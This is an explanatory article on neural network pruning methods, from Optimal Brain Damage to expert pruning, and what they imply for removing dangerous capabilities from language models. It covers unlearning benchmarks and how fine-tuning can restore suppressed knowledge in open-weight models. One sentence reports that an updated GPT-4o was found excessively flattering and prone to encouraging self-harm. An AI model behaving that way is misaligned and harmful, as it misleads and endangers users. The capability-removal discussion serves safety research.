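# What three decades of neural network pruning reveal about removing dangerous capabilities

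## What do pruning and removing a dangerous capability have in common?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller, so that it needs less storage and computation, while keeping what it can do. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. Removing a dangerous capability, such as expert knowledge of how to modify a virus, is a newer aim that uses some of the same tools. In both cases, someone changes or deletes parts of a trained network and checks what still works. But removing a capability is meant to destroy one ability and keep the rest, ideally in a way that makes the lost ability hard to restore.

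### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Its basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their layers also contain attention heads, each of which uses its own weights to compute how much every earlier token should influence the current one. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights. Researchers now routinely experiment on models with 7 billion.

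Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are on its training data. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a small dataset. It takes far less computation than the original training, and it can add a skill, change how the model responds or undo an earlier round of fine-tuning.

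### How pruning works

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, a review of 81 papers, give a compact definition. Write $f(x; W)$ for a network with weights $W$ applied to an input $x$. Pruning turns it into

$$f(x;\, M \odot W')$$

where $M$ is a mask with a one or a zero for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies mask and weights entry by entry. A zero in the mask deletes the weight. The prime on $W'$ is there because the surviving weights may change as well. The share of weights that are zero is the network's sparsity.

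Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Deleting single weights gives the finest control, but *From Local to Global* (2025) points out that a network with scattered zeros runs faster only with specialized software. Removing whole heads or layers leaves an ordinary, smaller network. The choice also matters for removing a capability, because deleting a neuron that many skills share damages all of them, while deleting a few of its weights might not.

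Nearly all the methods that Blalock and colleagues reviewed follow the same steps. Researchers train the network until it stops improving, score each weight or unit by importance, and delete those with the lowest scores. This lowers accuracy somewhat, so they retrain the network to recover it, and repeat the cycle if they want a smaller network. A mask holds the deleted weights at zero during retraining, so only the surviving weights change. Retraining a large language model in full is prohibitively expensive, so pruning one requires a shorter procedure. According to *From Local to Global*, recent methods prune after training, using a small sample of data.

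### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. Two datasets define the task: a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep.

Unlearning began with privacy. If a person asks a company to delete records it has already used to train a model, the clean solution is to discard the model and train a new one without those records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) writes this ideal result as $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data and $S$ the forget set. Retraining is expensive, so unlearning methods try to approximate that result by editing the existing model.

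A dangerous capability fits this scheme badly. The ability to build a weapon can't be equated with a list of documents, and a forget set can only be a sample of what contributes to it. The ideal then becomes $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model that never saw any example of the behavior, and in practice it may be impossible to list everything in $S^{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this harder problem and call the privacy version "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want nearly the reverse. They would use "machine unlearning" for the privacy version and other names, such as suppression or refusal, for most of what safety researchers do. Usage has not settled the dispute, but the standard for a removed capability is the same in both papers, a model that was never trained on the material.

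Most experiments on dangerous knowledge use a cruder measure, the multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing questions about actual weapons would have helped people seeking to cause harm, so the questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues give the total as 4,157. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 3,670: roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad exam of general and academic knowledge. A good unlearning method should lower the WMDP score toward 25% and leave the MMLU score roughly unchanged.

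Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may not be able to combine the facts into a working plan. The claim about low scores is less reliable than the one about high scores when someone has edited the model to lower its score. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed, because it includes no comparison with a model trained without the hazardous material. A model could score 25% because the knowledge is gone, or because the knowledge is intact and something downstream blocks its use.

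### Why open weights make this pressing

Li and colleagues mainly had closed models in mind. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and unlearns the hazardous knowledge before offering the model to the public. An attacker has little more than clever prompts and perhaps a supervised fine-tuning service, so knowledge that is merely hard to reach is reasonably well protected.

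Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily than those of closed models, and that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. It also estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a worrying capability found in a closed model today may soon have a close equivalent that is free to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) links China's embrace of open weights to a narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI.

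Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs do not help much either, because whoever runs the model can switch them off, so any protection has to be in the weights. Even there, Casper and colleagues concede, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and the practical goal is to make this onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much data, computing or effort someone with the weights needs to restore a removed capability.

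### Opposite aims, shared evidence

Someone who prunes for efficiency looks for the weights that matter least. The ideal mask has as many zeros as possible and barely raises the loss. If the loss rises, they retrain the network to bring it back down as quickly as possible.

Someone removing a capability looks for the weights that matter most to one skill and least to everything else. The loss on the forget set should rise, and the loss on the retain set should stay the same. Unlike in efficiency pruning, the forget-set loss must also stay high after someone else who has the weights fine-tunes the model, within some budget, to get the skill back. Recovery through fine-tuning makes pruning practical, but it is the main way that removing a capability fails.

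The pruning literature is useful to people who want to remove capabilities because it is a long record of researchers damaging networks on purpose and measuring what survived and what returned. Researchers have repeatedly found that networks can lose many weights with little or no loss of accuracy. This suggests redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network already do what a deleted part did, or can take it over. If the same holds for a dangerous skill, deleting one set of weights that supports it may leave another set in place. Retraining experiments provide evidence about how fast a damaged ability comes back, and methods for scoring weights provide evidence about where a skill is held. A method for compressing networks can be used to target one skill if it scores weights by their importance to a forget set instead of to the training data as a whole.

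These findings don't automatically carry over to removing a dangerous capability. Most pruning papers report average accuracy, usually on image classification. A weight can have almost no effect on average accuracy and still be essential to a rare skill, so a pruned network may lose that skill even if its average accuracy holds. Retraining also differs, because efficiency researchers typically have plenty of suitable data but hold the deleted weights at zero. An attacker may have much less data but can let every deleted weight change from zero. It isn't obvious in advance which of these differences matters more.

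The numbers in older pruning papers also deserve some suspicion. Of the 81 papers that Blalock and colleagues reviewed, a quarter compared their method with no other method, and half compared it with at most one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network design. General patterns that appear across such varied experiments are probably real, but an exact figure for how much of a network can be deleted applies only to the network and test that produced it.

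### Three things "removed" can mean

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) starts from a simple case. A model reports which attributes are present in an input, and someone trains it to stop reporting attribute B. The output for B becomes small. Has the model lost the ability to recognize B? The small output is compatible with three quite different situations:

1. The model declines to show the skill. It can still do the task, and training has only taught it to refuse. The right prompt may be enough to get the skill out.
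2. The model cannot currently perform the skill but regains it cheaply. No prompt works, yet a short round of fine-tuning restores it.
3. The skill must be learned as if new. Restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

Refusal training aims only at the first. The second may be enough for a closed model, at least while the company controls fine-tuning. Only the third gives lasting protection for an open-weight model, and ordinary testing cannot distinguish the third from the second.

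*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) demonstrated this with two small language models and a set of invented people, each with a made-up birthplace. Some versions of the models never learned the birthplaces in the forget set. Others learned them and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, which guaranteed that the facts were still encoded. Asking the models for the birthplaces barely distinguished the two groups, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Relearning separated them better, with scores of 0.65 to 0.80. In this test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the people in the forget set and measured how much its answers about the other half improved.

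Kaleem then tried established unlearning methods on the whole network. In several of the resulting models, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity detected no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never learned them. The unlearned models still relearned the facts much faster than that model learned them. These are small models and artificial facts, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere, but the pattern also appears in image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on such classifiers and could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information after using most of the methods.

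A model that has to learn a removed skill as if it were new can still draw on its general knowledge. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without training them to predict the reply when the king is in check. When they later supplied that training, the most advanced of these models picked up the skill with less than 1% of the data that a blank network needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase that contained none of the missing material. General chess knowledge had replaced most of the missing training data. A model with a skill removed should therefore be compared with a model of similar overall ability that was never taught the skill. Teaching such a model takes less data as models improve, so even a perfect removal would give less protection in a strong model than in a weak one.

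### Pruning from 1989 to 2026

- 1989: Janowsky, and Mozer and Smolensky, publish early pruning methods. LeCun, Denker and Solla present Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much each deletion would raise the error.
- 1993: Reed surveys what is already a sizable literature. Hassibi and colleagues have by now refined the 1989 approach in Optimal Brain Surgeon.
- 2015: Han and colleagues revive the old idea of deleting the smallest weights and apply it to modern deep networks.
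- 2019: Frankle and Carbin propose the lottery ticket hypothesis, which *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) summarizes as the idea that an untrained network contains subnetworks that can be trained to similar accuracy.
- 2020: Blalock and colleagues find that the field cannot say how much progress it has made, for want of common tests.
- 2023: SparseGPT and LLM-Pruner bring pruning to large language models.
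- 2026: *Small LLMs* (2026) sets pruning against training a small model from scratch, and *PCC* (2026) takes up the deletion of whole layers from large language models.

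## How does a pruning method decide which weights matter?

The direct way to learn how much a weight matters is to set it to zero, run the network on its data again and see how much the error rises. That takes one run per weight, which is laborious for a network with a few thousand weights and impractical for a language model with billions. Pruning methods instead give each weight a score that estimates its saliency, the rise in error from deleting it. Most of the scores below are simplified versions of two formulas from 1989 and 1992. The simplifications do little harm when the aim is a smaller network and the sparsity is moderate, but they are more of a problem when the aim is to remove a capability, because they leave out which weights can compensate for the loss of others.

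### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), started from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by its slope and curvature there. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta w_i$, the error $E$ changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

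Here $g_i$ is the gradient, the slope of the error along weight $i$. The $h$ terms are entries of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ measures how sharply the error curves when weight $i$ moves alone. An off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ measures how a change in one weight alters the effect of changing another. For a network of about 2,600 weights, the Hessian has some 6.5 million entries, which made it very difficult to compute at the time. Le Cun and colleagues therefore made three approximations:

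1. The "extremal" approximation assumes that pruning starts after training has settled at a minimum of the error. The slope there is zero in every direction, so the first sum vanishes.
2. The "quadratic" approximation treats the error near the minimum as a smooth bowl and ignores the higher-order terms.
3. The "diagonal" approximation assumes that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone. This removes the third sum.

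Only the second sum remains. Deleting a weight means changing it by $-w$, so its saliency is

$$s = \frac{h\,w^2}{2}$$

By this formula, a small weight can matter more than a large one if the error curves much more sharply along it. Computing the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The saliencies then serve as the scores in the usual cycle of deleting weights and retraining.

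Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognized handwritten and printed digits. It had 2,578 free parameters, many of which controlled several connections. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first. Random deletion raised the error so much that its curve did not fit on the same chart. The sum of the saliencies predicted the real error well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the real error rose above the prediction. They attribute the gap to the neglected off-diagonal terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms.

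With retraining, however, the error on both training and test data stayed almost the same up to 1,500 deletions, about 60% of the parameters. Retraining made it possible to keep deleting parameters long after the formula had stopped being accurate.

The researchers also pruned an earlier version of the digit network, which had 10,000 parameters. They judged from the saliencies that large groups of parameters were expendable, so they removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on new data, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. Saliency is always relative to some measure of error, and that measure can get much worse while the ability of interest stays intact. A large rise in forget-set loss therefore doesn't prove that a skill is gone.

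### Optimal Brain Surgeon

The diagonal approximation is the weakest of the three. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, examined the Hessians of several trained networks and found that all were strongly non-diagonal, typically with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian. It also estimates how low the error can stay when weight $q$ is removed and all the other weights are free to adjust, whereas Le Cun and colleagues had held the other weights fixed.

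In symbols, the task is to minimize $\frac{1}{2}\,\delta w^T H\,\delta w$ subject to the condition $e_q^T\,\delta w + w_q = 0$. The vector $e_q$ has a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, so the condition says that weight $q$ must end at zero. The standard technique for such problems adds the condition to the quantity being minimized, with an unknown multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\,\delta w^T H\,\delta w + \lambda\,(e_q^T\,\delta w + w_q)$$

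Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta w$ to zero gives $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1} e_q$. Putting this back into the condition gives $\lambda = w_q / [H^{-1}]_{qq}$, where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the $q$-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The two results are

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1} e_q \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

The first formula gives the change to each remaining weight when weight $q$ is deleted. The second gives the saliency, which is the increase in loss that remains after those changes. If the Hessian is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $1/h_{qq}$, no other weight changes, and the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. If the diagonal entries are also all equal, ranking weights by saliency is the same as ranking them by magnitude.

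The drawback is that this method requires the inverse Hessian. Hassibi and Stork found a way to build it in a single pass through the training data, but the matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would be 49 quintillion entries.

Hassibi and Stork's smallest test used a network with nine weights that had learned to compute XOR without error, outputting one when exactly one of its two inputs was one. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. Optimal Brain Surgeon then adjusted the other eight by its formula, which brought the error back to zero without retraining. After either of the other two deletions, retraining by gradient descent never brought the error to zero. When they trained the network again from other random starts, the simpler methods sometimes chose the right weight,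 but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

The choice of weight clearly decided whether the damage was permanent here, but this probably doesn't generalize to removing capabilities from language models, which have a great deal of spare capacity, while a nine-weight network has almost none. Hassibi and Stork also kept the deleted weight at zero during retraining, which an attacker has no reason to do.

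The larger tests were about efficiency. The MONK's problems are three small classification tasks that researchers had used in a competition between learning methods. Optimal Brain Surgeon cut the winning networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with the same accuracy and no retraining. On NETtalk, a task of learning to pronounce English text, Hassibi and Stork began with 5,546 weights, pruned to 2,438, retrained and pruned again to 1,560. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. (Their abstract contrasts the 1,560 with 18,000 weights, but those belonged to an older network by other researchers. The reduction from their own starting point is 72%.)

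### Two weights that back each other up

A case small enough to work by hand shows why the off-diagonal entries matter. Take two weights, both equal to 1 at the minimum of the error, with the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large off-diagonal entry means the two weights have nearly the same effect on the network's output, so raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the error.

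Deleting the first weight while holding the second at 1 raises the error by $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1.0$, which is the first weight's saliency under Optimal Brain Damage.

If the second weight can adjust when the first is deleted, the formula moves it from 1 to 1.9, which compensates for most of the deletion. The relevant entry of the inverse Hessian is $2/(2^2 - 1.8^2) = 2/0.76$, or about 2.63, so the error rises by only $1/(2 \times 2.63) = 0.19$.

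Finally, suppose we delete both weights. With nothing left to adjust, the error rises by $\frac{1}{2}(2 + 2 + 2 \times 1.8) = 3.8$. Adding the two Optimal Brain Damage scores would have predicted an increase of 2.0, and adding the two Optimal Brain Surgeon scores would have predicted 0.38, a tenth of the actual increase.

Suppose that these two weights carry a dangerous skill and that the error is the loss on the forget set. Optimal Brain Surgeon's saliency is 0.19 for each weight, so someone who ranks weights by it may pass over both as unimportant. Deleting just one raises the loss by 1.0, which may look like substantial progress, but a little fine-tuning can move the other weight to 1.9 and undo four-fifths of the damage. Removing the skill requires deleting both weights, and neither score alone shows this, because measuring importance one weight at a time misses backups.

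Adding up the effects of deleting each weight separately can also overestimate the damage. If the off-diagonal entry were $-1.8$, deleting either weight alone would still raise the error by 1.0, but deleting both would raise it by only 0.2, because their effects largely cancel. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* looks for such combinations, pointing out that even Optimal Brain Surgeon chooses one weight at a time without considering which others will be deleted later. It starts with a list of weights to delete and repeatedly swaps one on the list for one off it, keeping the swap if the new list would raise the error less once the off-diagonal terms are counted. This method beat other selection methods at high sparsity.

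No such search can be complete for a large model. Seven billion weights form about 24 quintillion pairs, and backups may come in groups of five or fifty rather than in pairs.

### Cheaper scores

Later methods save computation by dropping more of the Hessian, or by restricting it to one layer at a time. The table lists the four that come up most often. In it, $w$ is the weight, $g$ is the gradient, and $x$ is the list of the weight's input values over a sample of data.

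| Method | Score | What it ignores | Place in 2025–2026 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w \rvert$ | All differences in curvature, and the data | Usual baseline |
| SNIP | $\lvert w \cdot g \rvert$ | Curvature and all interactions | Absent from the 2026 comparisons described below |
| SparseGPT | $w^2/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, with $H$ from one layer's inputs | Effects beyond the layer | Standard for language models |
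| Wanda | $\lvert w \rvert \cdot \lVert x \rVert$ | Effects beyond the layer, and interactions within it | Standard for language models |

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, which amounts to assuming that the error curves equally in every direction. Han, Tran and colleagues gave it its modern form in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015). They set a threshold for each layer in proportion to the spread of its weights, deleted the weights below it, retrained the rest and repeated the process. Retraining was critical to their results. They knew of the argument that second derivatives make pruning more accurate, and noted that these need additional computation. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), researchers had noticed by 2016 that magnitude pruning can remove a weight before the removal of others makes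 it important, which is the two-weight problem again.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) prunes before training, when the weights are still random and their size means little. It scores each connection by how fast the loss starts to change as the connection is scaled down. This score is the weight times its gradient, and SNIP keeps the connections where it is largest in absolute value. Weight times gradient is the first term of the Taylor expansion of the loss, a term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped because the gradient is zero at the end of training. But the gradient is zero only for the training data as a whole. Because training trades skills off against one another, the gradient for a single skill may not be zero, so weight times gradient can also score a trained model's weights by their importance to that skill.

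Lee and colleagues computed the scores from images of a single digit, and the surviving weights in the first layer traced the shape of that digit. This picture makes SNIP's choice of individual weights look more important than it was. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, shuffled SNIP's deletions at random within each layer before training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The scores were useful only for deciding how many weights to delete from each layer. The same shuffling lowered accuracy for magnitude pruning after training, and for SNIP when it was used later than initialization, so the fault seems to lie in scoring an untrained network and not in the formula. A map of "important" weights for a dangerous skill could mislead in the same way unless someone runs a comparable control.

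### Scoring the weights of large language models

Magnitude pruning works well on image classifiers and fails badly on many language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, deleted half the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, without retraining. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is undecided at each step, so lower is better. The original model scored 8.35. Magnitude pruning raised this to about 43,000, while SparseGPT left it at 8.21. (The slight improvement seems to be peculiar to that test set.)

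SparseGPT is Optimal Brain Surgeon applied to one layer at a time. Instead of the error of the whole model, it tries to keep each layer's outputs close to what they were on a small sample of text. If $X$ holds the layer's inputs on that sample, $W$ its original weights and $M \odot \hat{W}$ the pruned and adjusted ones, the quantity to minimize is

$$\lVert W X - (M \odot \hat{W}) X \rVert^2$$

This expression is exactly quadratic in the weights, so Hassibi and Stork's formulas for deleting a weight hold without the approximations they needed for a whole network. The Hessian, $XX^T$, is also smaller, with one row per input to the layer instead of one per weight in the model.

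Even so, each output of the layer has its own set of deleted weights and would need its own inverse Hessian. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by working through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights they have not yet reached, which lets all the outputs share the same inverses. This leaves fewer weights that can be adjusted to compensate for each deletion, but the method can process 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

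Wanda, introduced by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, simplifies SparseGPT further by keeping only the diagonal of its Hessian and leaving the surviving weights unchanged. Each weight's score is then its size times the size of its input. They describe this as a renaissance of Optimal Brain Damage, with one layer's output in place of the whole network's error. Under this score, a weight on a strong input can matter more than a larger weight on a weak one. In language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few internal features are around 100 times larger than the rest, and deleting them wrecks the model's predictions.

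Pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, 7.22 with SparseGPT and 17.29 with magnitude pruning. Wanda took about half a second to compute its scores, while SparseGPT took more than three minutes. Magnitude pruning did worse partly because of how it compared weights. When Sun and colleagues ranked each weight only against others attached to the same input, so that differences between inputs could not distort the ranking, magnitude pruning's perplexity fell to 8.86.

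Ignoring interactions therefore does little harm at 50% sparsity, but it does more when fewer weights are left. At 70% sparsity, Wanda's perplexity was 84.50, and adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 29.65. In the 1989 digit network, single-weight scores were also reliable for early deletions but increasingly wrong for later ones.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, put the three methods into one formula. If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, the average squared change in its output is

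$$\varepsilon^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^T)$$

where $\Sigma$ records how large the inputs are and how they vary together. Magnitude pruning treats $\Sigma$ as the identity matrix, Wanda keeps its diagonal and SparseGPT uses all of it. Gupte and colleagues pruned four models to 50% sparsity and checked how well an existing tool for interpreting their internal activity still worked. Magnitude pruning generally did the most damage, as the formula predicts. But on Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied most closely, Wanda came out slightly ahead of SparseGPT on eight of nine measures despite using less information. A more faithful score for each layer doesn't guarantee a better network.

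Ilin and Richtárik (2026) ran into the same limit in *QK-Wanda*. They note that Wanda's score exactly measures the error that deleting a single weight adds to a layer's output, but that the error from deleting several weights is not generally the sum of their individual errors. Their method scores weights in two linked parts of an attention head by their effect on the product of the two. It cut the error in that product by 60% on average at 50% sparsity. Several models improved as a result, but Llama-3.1-70B had substantially higher perplexity than with Wanda, even though the error in the product had fallen.

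Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT are still the methods researchers usually use for comparison. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as a common baseline that performs poorly on large models, and Wanda as comparable to SparseGPT with much less computation. *F-WANDA* (2026) tests a new variant of Wanda against all three, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses magnitude pruning and Wanda. Developers who want to release a smaller model may prefer to remove whole structures and then train the result to imitate the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) does this with a Polish language model.

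Wanda and SparseGPT both judge weights using inputs from a sample of text, and researchers long treated the choice of sample as a minor detail. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to delete 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, varying only the 128 passages of sample text. The pruned model kept 0.4% of its original score on coding tests when the sample was ordinary web text, and 52.3% when it was an even mix of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. On general language and knowledge tests, it kept 60.7% of its original score with the web text and 59.7% with the mix. The weights that coding depended on had looked unimportant because almost nothing in the web sample used them.

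## How much of a network can be removed, and what is lost first?

Researchers have deleted about 90% of the weights in some image classifiers without losing accuracy, provided they retrained the network. Large language models tolerate less pruning. Current ones can often lose about half of their weights, usually without retraining, with a modest drop in their average score, but particular abilities can decline much more than the average. Which abilities decline first depends partly on which parts are deleted. Models tend to get worse at handling rare cases, solving hard problems and recalling facts before they get worse at using information in the prompt.

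### Limits measured between 2013 and 2024

*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (Denil, Shakibi and colleagues, 2013) was an early measurement of redundancy in deep networks, made without deleting any weights. Denil and colleagues wrote a layer's weights as the product of two smaller matrices, $W = UV$, fixed $U$ in advance and trained only $V$. For example, a layer with 784 inputs and 500 neurons has 392,000 weights. If $U$ has 39 columns, $V$ has 39 × 500 = 19,500 entries, so training sets only 5% as many numbers as usual, and multiplying $U$ by $V$ gives the full set of weights. In the best case, they could predict more than 95% of a network's weights with no drop in accuracy. This shows that the weights hold little independent information, but not how many of them can be set to zero, because the network still uses the predicted weights in its calculations.

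Han and colleagues set weights to zero, cutting the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and its larger successor VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned and retrained each network repeatedly. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of the weights before accuracy fell. VGG-16's largest layer kept 4% of its weights, while its first layer kept 58%. They suspect that a first layer has less redundancy because it receives only three color channels.

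Attention heads look even more expendable than weights when removed one at a time. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested a translation model and BERT, a 2018 language model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in one part of the translation model made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing four of those raised the score. Far fewer heads could be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, the translation model held up only until it had lost 20% of them, and BERT until it had lost 40%. Both then declined sharply. Heads can back each other up, as in the two-weight example, so removing one alone can hide its importance.

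Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted whole layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. In these models, each layer adds its output to a running total:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)})$$

If a block of layers barely changes the total, the model may work without it. Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the total before and after each block, deleted the block with the smallest angle and, in some runs, fine-tuned briefly to repair the damage. As they deleted more layers, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed almost flat and then dropped abruptly to chance. The share of layers they could delete before the drop varied by model, from 45% to 55% in Llama-2 models to 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and only 20% in Qwen models. Fine-tuning moved these thresholds slightly.

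### Deleting experts from current models

Many leading open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-122B has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. Its experts hold 116 billion of its 122 billion weights, so deleting experts is the most direct way to shrink it. If the router would have selected a deleted expert, it selects the next-ranked one instead.

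Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score an expert by the size of its output, multiplied by the weight the router gives that output and averaged over the tokens that use the expert:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_k} g_k(x)\,\lVert f_k(x)\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_k$ is the set of tokens that use expert $k$, $g_k$ is the router's weight and $f_k$ is the expert's output. Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 without retraining, and performance on code generation stayed within 2% of the original models. This result depended heavily on which experts they deleted. Kimi-K2 averaged 0.624 on coding tests when they chose experts by this score, but 0.056 when they deleted the least-used experts instead.

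This score, called REAP, still treats each expert separately. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) also measures how strongly each pair of experts contributes to the same tokens. The method puts these values in a matrix $F$ and deletes the set of experts that minimizes $p^T F p$, where $p$ has a one for each deleted expert and a zero for each one kept. If the off-diagonal entries are set to zero, it picks the same experts as REAP. With those entries included, it beat REAP on an agentic coding test in every comparison at 50% deletion, by up to 6.1%. The interactions that Le Cun and colleagues left out in 1989 therefore matter for whole experts too, and again they matter most when a large share of the network is removed.

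*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B with no statistically detectable loss on the main coding benchmark. Almost all the damage was to other abilities. But the best method for choosing which experts to remove from one model did significantly worse on the other, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

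Removing half the experts lowers scores on broader tests. *OMP-MoE* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using eight tests of reasoning and knowledge. REAP lowered the average score from 0.682 to 0.591, and the paper's own method lowered it to 0.643.

| Model | Parts deleted | Share deleted | Before | After | Retraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Weights | 89% | 42.78% error | 42.77% error | Repeated | Han and colleagues |
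| VGG-16 | Weights | 93% | 31.50% error | 31.34% error | Repeated | Han and colleagues |
| Llama-2-70B | Layers | About 40% | MMLU about 69% | Nearly unchanged | Brief | Gromov and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Experts | 50% | Coding 0.580 | Coding 0.515 | None | Lasby and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Experts, by REAP | 50% | Average 0.682 | Average 0.591 | None | *OMP-MoE* |

Removing whole parts of a model can degrade it sooner if it has no experts. In *PIP* (2025), removing 12.5% of OPT-6.7B raised its perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6, and removing 31% raised it to 35.3.

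### Why so much can go

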